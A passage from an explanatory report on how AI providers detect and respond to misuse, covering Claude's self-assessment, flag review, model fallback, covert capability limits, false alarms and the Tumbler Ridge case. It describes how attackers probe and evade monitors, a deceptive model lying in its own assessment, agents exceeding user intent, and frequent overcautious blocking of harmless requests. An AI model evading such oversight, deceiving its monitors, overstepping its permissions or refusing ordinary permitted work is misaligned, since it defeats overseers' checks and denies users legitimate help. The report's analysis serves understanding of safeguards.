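- one sentence on what led to the assessment

The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

The method is cheap because of the KV cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed. When Claude finishes an answer, the whole conversation is still in the cache, so the only new work is to process the instruction and write the assessment. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computation at less than 2% on real traffic, with an output of about ten tokens. (Ten tokens could hold the labels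 but hardly the sentence of explanation, so the figure may leave that out.)

Training had two stages, according to 凤凰网. In the first, the stronger Claude Mythos Preview wrote assessments of example conversations using Anthropic's full safety rules, and the company trained Claude to reproduce them. The loss covered only the assessments, which kept Claude from also learning to imitate the harmful messages in the examples.

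The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated conversations. It scored each assessment on six points: a valid format, the verdict on harm, the category, the subcategory, whether Claude had refused, and how close the priority score came to the teacher's.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of what the classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority cases. Performance depends heavily on the model's ability. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, all at the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, which suggests the two tests used different material or counted violations differently.

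Anthropic also tested what happens when a type of harm is missing from the training examples. It removed either all cyberattacks or all financial fraud, and the catch rate for the missing type barely fell, staying at 80% or higher for fraud. This suggests that the company does not have to teach the assessor each type of misuse separately. However, Claude already knew a great deal about fraud from its general training, so a harm that the model does not understand would be a harder test.

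### What self-assessment has found

Self-assessment did poorly as a real-time block, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's test. 凤凰网 explains that attackers can see at once which wording was blocked and keep changing it until something passes. Anthropic therefore runs the method offline, where a flag has no immediate effect that the user could notice. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in a day go to the safety team.

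The system has been in use since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer (one whose own software sends requests to Claude), which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for "pig-butchering" scams, in which fraudsters build up a victim's trust before taking their money.

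Other flags concerned prompt injection and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train competing models. Some concerned actions that Claude took while working as an agent and that the user had not authorised.

The child-abuse case is good evidence for grouping but little evidence about recall, because even a detector that caught only 1% of 100,000 violations would have raised 1,000 flags on one account. A person who sends three dangerous requests and leaves is much harder to find.

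Grouping flags also cannot reveal harm that never produces a flag. Every request from a click farm could be assessed as clean, and many clean assessments together look like normal use. Hierarchical summarisation passes on a description of each exchange, so the next stage can still detect that the same user has clicked the same advertisement all day. Self-assessment detects a task split up within one conversation, because Claude can see the whole conversation, but it could miss a task split over several conversations.

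When specialists set off the same false alarm every day, an administrator can partly fix the problem by adding a note to the assessment instruction, for instance that the user has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then no longer flags work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else.

### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier. That classifier makes mistakes of its own, so the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be higher or lower.

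Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the reference classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. It may catch none of the remaining 200 or all of them, so its true recall lies somewhere between 62% and 82%. The lower end is more likely if the two detectors share blind spots, and there is a reason to expect that they do. Claude learned to assess conversations by imitating a stronger Claude model, and, as 凤凰网 points out, whatever the teacher fails to understand the student will miss too. (Comparing the catches of two detectors can give an estimate of what both missed, but only under assumptions about how their errors relate.)

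The false positive rate has the same weakness. If self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the reference missed, the test counts the flag as a false alarm. Since the method has found real misuse that other tools missed, some of the 1% may be correct flags.

The high-priority figure is probably more trustworthy, because serious cases tend to be clearer and two classifiers are less likely to both be wrong about them. It is also more relevant to a system that sends only the top of a ranked list to people.

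### Can a model that was talked into helping report itself?

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment questions the same model in the same conversation, so it relies on the act of reflection to break the attacker's framing. If the framing holds, the model gives the harmful answer and then reports nothing wrong. A small external classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from the jailbreak or false persona that persuaded the main model to cooperate.

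The blocking test supports the objection. Of the attacks that would have succeeded without self-assessment, about two thirds (54 out of 79) still succeeded with it. In those cases, the attacker got both a harmful answer and an assessment that did not stop it. The attackers could see each block and try again, which users cannot do when the assessment runs offline, so the test exaggerates the danger for the system as Anthropic runs it. It still shows that a determined person can talk the model into both the answer and the assessment.

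The Mythos 5 incident also supports this. During the run, the model kept calling the real internet simulated, but copies of the model that saw only single tool results usually recognised it as real. The copies had the same abilities and lacked only the conversation. A model assessing itself always does so inside the conversation, where a mistaken premise can carry over into its verdict.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls the gap between answering and judging in the BELLS tests a lack of "metacognitive coherence", and argues that simple additions around a model, such as a second prompt, could make use of its unused judgement. Self-assessment is one such addition. But the BELLS researchers asked for the classification separately from the answer, so their result doesn't show how well a model judges a conversation in which it has already cooperated.

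*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on a different task. It tested 12 models for unsupported conclusions about their users and compared each model's audit of its own conclusions with an outside judge's ratings. Models that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them according to the judge (rank correlation −0.60). Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13%, but the judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. The correlation is very uncertain with only 12 models, and the likely explanation is that some models label their own work more leniently than others. Anthropic's training should reduce that problem by teaching Claude to match one standard. Still, if a new model produced fewer flags than the last, Anthropic could not tell from the count alone whether misuse had fallen or the new model was more lenient.

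The most useful test would separate the conversations in which Claude refused from those in which it helped. When Claude refuses, nobody has persuaded it to help, and a correct assessment is easy. The headline 78% combines both groups. If Claude had refused in 70% of the reference cases and flagged 95% of those, it would have flagged only 38% of the cases in which it helped. The 70% and 95% are made up for illustration, but the assessment already records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate the real figures.

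Self-assessment is therefore reasonable as an addition to independent checks, but not as a replacement. It should work best against people who misuse a model in volume and don't design their requests to fool the assessment. Running it offline makes it harder for attackers to learn how to fool it, because they get feedback only when the company acts on an account, not after every attempt. O’Shei likewise expects companies to keep both self-checks and fixed controls that the model's reasoning cannot override. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several layers.

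The objection is stronger when the model itself may be misbehaving. A model that deliberately deceived its user could also lie in its assessment, as 凤凰网 notes, even without an attacker. The flags for unauthorised actions by Claude show that it reports some of its own mistakes, but they are weak evidence about a model that deliberately hides its actions.

### Storage, privacy and the customer's own cloud

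A provider that deletes each conversation after analysing it can't compare it with later ones. Many businesses had arranged for Anthropic to delete their conversations this way, under the name zero data retention. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day logs for its most capable models. This changed the terms only for organisations with such an arrangement, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

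Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models with data retention. Some hold legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 customers, announced it in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention.

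Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that somebody is using stolen or leaked credentials. According to Pogorelec, they can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

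When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case from its cloud storage or through an API and decides what to do. The team can also feed the case into its usual security software. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google operates the monitoring, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

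This arrangement leaves the customer with work as well as data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A bank's security team knows which employees should be testing its network, so it may judge a flag better than an outsider could, but a smaller company may have nobody free to read it.

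Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or a runaway agent, but fails when the customer is the one misusing the model. If the API customer with 100,000 child-abuse violations had used this system, and the system had looked for such material, the flags would have gone to that customer. Anthropic limits the risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and the checks on individual requests still run.

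Separate storage probably also makes it harder to connect activity across customers. If an operation uses stolen accounts at ten companies, each company may see one tenth of it, and no human reviewer at Anthropic can compare the ten cases.

OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but the flags go to OpenAI itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under keys that the customer controls. Automated analysis then sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. OpenAI would therefore learn of a problem even if the customer preferred to ignore it, but it would have to decide what to do about the account without being able to read its conversations.

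## What happens automatically when an output is flagged

A flag records only that a case looks suspicious. The company decides in advance what the system does next, and that choice determines how much harm a mistake does. Users would hardly notice a classifier that is usually wrong if its flags only went into a log, but the same classifier would make the service unusable if every flag closed an account. The response also gives information about the classifier to users, including some who are trying to evade it.

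### From a log entry to a blocked account

| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | What someone probing the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing at once, though a reviewer may later read the exchange | Nothing |
| Add a warning | A moment's irritation | That something in the exchange triggered a check |
| Steer the answer | A vaguer or weaker answer | Little, unless the system announces it |
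| Hold the answer while a further check runs | A wait | Possibly that the exchange looked suspicious |
| Hand the request to a weaker model | A weaker answer, often for the rest of the conversation | The verdict, and often the subject that triggered it |
| Stop the answer midway | An unusable fragment | The verdict, roughly where the score crossed the threshold, and the text before that point |
| Refuse | No answer | The verdict, and often the subject |
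| Limit the account | All use of the service, including unrelated work | That the company noticed a pattern, but not which requests gave it away |

Some of these responses apply to a person rather than a single request. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for developers, describes delaying answers to a user who may be breaking the rules until further checks have finished. The user then gets either the full answer or nothing. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's "safety identifier", a code that the developer supplies for each person using its product. If the developer supplies no codes, OpenAI may have to restrict the developer's whole organisation for what one person did.

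Attackers can learn from whether a request is refused, and Anthropic tries to make them pay for that information. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges developers for requests blocked before any output appears if the classifiers flagged them for biology, for building competing AI models or for extracting the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free. Anthropic charges where it has measured the fewest false positives, so fewer innocent users pay for requests blocked by mistake.

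The charge for a blocked request is small. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, and 200,000 of them cost $800. Anyone who sends that many also leaves 200,000 flags in the logs, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the charge.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is a clear example of fallback, which means passing a flagged request to a weaker model. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). Anthropic told the user each time this happened.

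The reasoning is that the danger comes from what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. A biology student who triggers the classifier by accident still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8, and an attacker who triggers it gets nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered the public. Because a false alarm does much less harm when it leads to an Opus 4.8 answer instead of a refusal, the company can set a lower threshold.

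This works only if the weaker model is safe enough in the relevant subject, so the fallback has to change as models improve. Anthropic now sends Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and its flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so its flagged biology requests also go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning instead of sending them to a weaker model, presumably because the reasoning of a slightly weaker Claude is also worth copying.

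One false alarm can affect later answers in the same conversation. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the switch may not last, because the request that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. If they have, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for a block that would probably recur, but it also prolongs the effect of a mistaken one.

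*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how these switches affected independent tests. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 15% of them. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap between their pass rates doesn't exactly measure the effect of a switch.

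On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A fall that large probably means blocked questions counted as wrong, since a strong fallback model would have answered many of them correctly.

OpenAI had used the same method before Fable 5 existed. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's monitors send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the whole request moves to the other model, and that the programmer sees a notice and can report a mistake with a feedback command.

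OpenAI does not always substitute another model. In its example for the later GPT-5.5, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw, to confirm that a repair works. The default model returns a notice that the chat was flagged and a suggestion to rephrase the request. Anthropic also tells users that editing the message often helps. This advice is useful to people whose harmless questions were badly worded, but attackers can follow it too.

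### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that the launch announcement did not mention. According to the original system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, the model would deliberately give less effective help with developing frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure. It would do this without switching to another model and without the user knowing.

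*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full. The possible methods included changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the terms. It feared speeding up rivals that might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

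The company's case for secrecy was partly technical. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard, it said, can be narrower, with very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts part of this argument, because automated attacks use the result of each attempt to choose the next, and a slightly worse answer is much harder to score than a refusal.

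Honest users, like attackers, struggle to recognise a degraded answer. They cannot report false alarms they don't notice, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. The company could also widen the limits without outsiders noticing. A log-only response gives an attacker equally little feedback without misleading anyone about the quality of an answer, but it does not prevent the harm.

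The essay also describes an effect on people the safeguard may never have flagged, which the 0.03% figure does not include. In the day after the release, the essay's author talked to many friends working on AI safety. Almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limits, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolies.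 Making the safeguard visible addresses the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection.

Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down on secrecy and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, apologizing and warning that users might see more false positives. The next day, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) to match.

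In a comment under the essay, a reader described checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the model switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The work remained good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Fable 5's false alarms

Many of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. If a jailbreak shifts the classifier's boundary slightly, only requests in this margin get through, and the dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

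| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | At launch, Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| June 10 | The question "What is protein?" causes a switch to the weaker model |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces a new cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging more often |
| August 7 | Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology switches |
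| September 1 | With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

The first figure counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged in its shadow deployment. A classifier that flagged 0.1% of requests at random would trigger in about 5% of 50-request sessions. The average also doesn't show differences between users, since a novelist might never see a switch while a biologist at launch would have seen them constantly. By the time Understanding AI published its account of the protein question, Fable 5 was answering it normally.

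The June 30 change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's own account, then, the change gave programmers more false alarms and blocked something attackers could easily get from other models.

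Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct ones. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows the new model to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. The comparison is with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those included the June 30 classifier, some of the reduction only reversed an earlier increase.

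### When the response depends on who is asking

Some harmless and harmful requests are identical, so even better classifiers will raise some false alarms. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cybersecurity rules divides requests into four groups. Anthropic prohibits work such as ransomware and allows work such as debugging. The two groups in between are low-risk tasks, many of which it allows, and high-risk tasks, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do such testing every day, and only their authorisation distinguishes them from criminals. Anthropic intends to block high-risk tasks until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

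Verification helps by identifying a group with a lower base rate of criminal requests. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 requests for a break-in test from the general public are criminal, so blocking them all inconveniences 49 legitimate users for each criminal stopped. If only one in 5,000 such requests from verified professionals is criminal, the same block inconveniences 4,999 legitimate users for each criminal. A rule that is sensible for the public can therefore be a bad one for a vetted group.

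Anthropic's solution is to offer Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. At launch, the company gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders of important software. By September, it also had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave security teams certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Biologists in that program use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, and the protections in other fields stay on.

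OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The most permissive of its several levels covers authorised break-in testing and comes with stronger verification and tighter account controls. For biology, OpenAI considers eligible researchers at approved organisations. In August 2026, it also released GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI trained this model to refuse fewer high-risk requests and offers it only through a vetted programme called Daybreak. A company can switch off an outer classifier for one customer, but refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, which is a reason to train a separate version.

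After verification, risk depends less on the request and more on who is using the account. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login can use capabilities that the public cannot, so verified accounts need closer monitoring in some respects, even though they trigger fewer blocks. OpenAI limits the damage by forbidding companies to extend their trusted access to customers or other outsiders.

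These programmes also leave out legitimate users who don't belong to an approved organisation. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A self-taught security researcher or a biologist at a small foreign university still has to use the public model and accept its false alarms.

A company can also distinguish between users less formally. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. Users do not have to apply for this, but they cannot tell what would earn them more trust.

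### When a check times out or crashes

If a check fails and returns no verdict, the system can either fail open (let the request through unchecked) or fail closed (block it).

The cascade in the earlier worked example caught about 85 harmful exchanges among 1,000,000 a day. If the whole cascade stopped for ten minutes, about 6,900 exchanges would arrive, and it would normally have caught 0.6 harmful ones among them. Failing closed would therefore refuse more than 11,000 harmless requests for each harmful exchange the cascade would have caught, compared with about five wrongly flagged in normal operation.

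For mild harms, this favours letting traffic through and checking it offline afterwards. The conclusion can reverse for severe harms, since a single detailed answer about a weapon cannot be taken back. It can also reverse if attackers can notice or cause an outage, because they will send their requests while the check is down rather than at the usual rate the calculation assumes. A system that fails open should therefore look the same to users whether or not its checks are running.

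The choice is easier if only one stage has failed. If the second stage crashes while the first still works, the system can allow everything the first stage clears and withhold only what it escalates, which is about 380 exchanges in ten minutes instead of 6,900. If the first stage is a topic classifier, as in OpenAI's biology monitor, a crash of the second stage need only interrupt conversations about biology.

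A failure of the first stage is harder to handle. If that stage normally escalates 5.5% of traffic, sending everything to the second stage would give it about 18 times its usual load, and it would probably fail too. Sending all requests to a weaker model until the first stage recovers is a better compromise, if the weaker model has enough capacity and working checks of its own.

Capacity can run out in ordinary use too. If the fallback model is overloaded when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API fails closed, meaning that it does not try the fallback and the refusal stands. The API may then name a model that the developer can try directly. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough fallback capacity for the refusals they expect, because otherwise a rise in false alarms leads to outright refusals instead of switches to the fallback model.

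If a check times out, the system can also wait. A chatbot can hold back the next few words while the system repeats the check, but only briefly, or the user will give up. An unattended agent can wait much longer. Since its next command might delete a database, it should normally stop until the check returns or a person approves the command. Meanwhile, it can still read files if fixed rules allow that without a check.

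Whichever rule a company chooses, the log should record "not checked" separately from "checked and found harmless". If both are logged as having no flag, nobody can tell later which exchanges were never checked.

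## Human review, account bans and reports to the authorities

Companies generally want a person to review a case before they close an account or report a user to the police, because a mistake can do lasting damage to an innocent person, whereas switching a user to a weaker model by mistake is usually just a nuisance. A reviewer can also consider context that a classifier's score leaves out, such as whether a violent scene belongs to a novel the user has been writing for months.

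### The path of a case

Companies divide the work differently, but a serious case can go through six steps.

1. Triage places the case in a queue.
2. A first reviewer dismisses it, acts on it or escalates it.
3. A specialist investigates the cases that the first reviewer cannot settle.
4. The company decides whether to warn the user, close the account or do nothing.
5. If the law requires it or somebody may be in danger, the company reports the case to an outside body.
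6. The user can appeal.

Triage depends on how severe the harm would be, how soon it could happen and how likely the flag is to be correct. These factors can conflict. Suppose one flagged account has a 95% chance of belonging to a spammer, and another has a 5% chance of belonging to someone planning to attack a school tomorrow. A queue sorted by confidence would put the suspected spammer first. It makes more sense to rank cases by likelihood multiplied by severity, then move a case up if waiting would make the review useless.

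OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which the first reviewer decides whether the activity breaks the rules, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and whether the case needs more detailed review. Reviewers can also dismiss a case or give it low priority. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where investigators rate the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

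Specialists are also needed where the harm is technical, because a general reviewer could hardly judge such a case in five minutes. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, September 2026) described a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, although the company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines.

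### What reviewers can see

OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They work in secure systems with limited access and have a duty of confidentiality. In a 2025 statement quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the company said a small team authorised to block accounts handles threats to others. Anthropic similarly restricts access to its 30-day logs.

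Reviewers who see more of a private conversation are less likely to misjudge it, but they also intrude more on the user's privacy. Most of the users affected have done nothing wrong. In the earlier worked example, the two-stage cascade flags about 500 exchanges a day, and about 410 of them are harmless.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

At five minutes each, 500 flags take

500 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours

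An eight-hour shift may include six productive hours after breaks, training and meetings, so the company needs seven reviewers on duty each day. The single weak classifier, with its 10,000 flags a day, would need about 140 reviewers, rather than the 105 given earlier, which assumed eight productive hours. Each of the seven reviewers would find about 12 harmful exchanges a day, compared with about two every three days for each of the 140.

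Seven reviewers can read 504 cases a day, barely more than the 497 the cascade flags on average. Even if flags arrived independently, their number would exceed 504 by chance on more than a third of days. Under that assumption, an eighth reviewer would make such days rare, but real flags come in bursts, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads.

Suppose an update to the classifier adds 100 false alarms a day. The backlog grows by 93 cases a day, and after a month a new case waits more than five days for its first review. If the company drops the cases its reviewers can't reach, about 13 of the 85 harmful exchanges that the cascade catches each day go unread. The two classifiers together miss 14 or 15, so dropping these cases nearly doubles the number of misses, even though the classifiers' recall hasn't changed. Good triage reduces the damage by leaving the least dangerous cases unread. Reviewers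 could also spend four minutes on each case instead of five, but they would probably make more mistakes, which are harder to notice than a backlog.

### Deferring to the machine

People who work with an automated adviser tend to rely on it too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

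Experienced reviewers are less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but they still sometimes do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

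Neither experiment involved content moderation. A review queue may also produce the opposite habit. Five out of six flags in the worked example are false alarms, so a tired reviewer may start dismissing flags without much thought. In the experiment with Claude Code's permission requests, testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. In both situations, one answer is nearly always right and takes little effort to give.

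A company can hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has made a first judgement, so that the score doesn't influence that judgement. The reviewer will still know that the case was flagged, unless the company mixes ordinary traffic or test cases with known answers into the review queue.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

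OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided against it because they did not see the "credible and imminent" danger to others that OpenAI required for a referral.

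*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed that September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In his quoted statement, he does not address whether the investigators recommended a report.

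After the ban, she opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning offenders failed to detect. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own customer service had encouraged banned users to open new accounts.

In a letter dated two weeks after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier on its criteria for referrals. The company had made the criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

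OpenAI seems to have loosened its reporting criteria before the attack, but this did not help because the case was already closed. O'Leary does not mention the company re-examining cases it had decided under the old standard. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans for violence when it changed the criteria, it might have reported this one in time. Such a review would have taken little work compared with reading new flags, because reviewers had already identified these accounts.

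The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds for violence. The threshold checks have little to do with the failure in June, when the classifier flagged the account and people read the conversations. OpenAI's failure to stop the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion after the first alert was similar because responders had the important facts but misjudged them.

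OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). The province sued OpenAI in September. On December 3, a US judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

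Four days later, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. It argued that a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which applies when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, does not apply to it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also said that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It added that after updates in autumn 2025, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

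These figures describe the model's behaviour and don't settle whether the company should have called the police. They could even strengthen the plaintiffs' argument, because account-level monitoring should detect a pattern of 1,800 refusals to one person. The strength of that argument depends heavily on how many of the refusals came before the ban and how many came from the second account.

### How much evidence should a report require?

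One argument for a lower standard is that a company sees only what the user types, while the police may know about a gun licence or an earlier emergency call. Weak evidence from several sources can add up to strong evidence. A rule that requires imminence also works poorly for attacks prepared over a long time. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a perfectly informed reviewer in June 2025 might have concluded that it was not imminent. OpenAI's public wording still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, which leaves a lot to reviewers' interpretation.

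Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, favours requiring companies to report violent threats instead of letting them decide whether to do so. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine its safety systems.

However, referrals to the police can reduce users' privacy. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) gives the authorities user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A referral gives the police information without a court considering whether they should have it, so a low standard for referrals would weaken the policy's protection.

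A lower standard would also produce many false reports. Suppose 100 million people use a service and ten of them are planning an attack. A very accurate review process that reports eight of the ten and only one in 100,000 of everyone else would still report 1,000 innocent people, or 125 for every attacker reported. A looser standard that catches a ninth attacker but doubles the rate of false reports would add another 1,000 innocent people. Each false report could bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing fiction or having a mental health crisis, and many poor reports could lead the police to take the good ones less seriously.

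People who fear a report may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including people a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. Some would move to a service with weaker monitoring. Van Rootselaar's stated plan to switch models shows that stricter safeguards can drive a dangerous user elsewhere, but one case is not enough to estimate how many others a lower reporting standard would deter.

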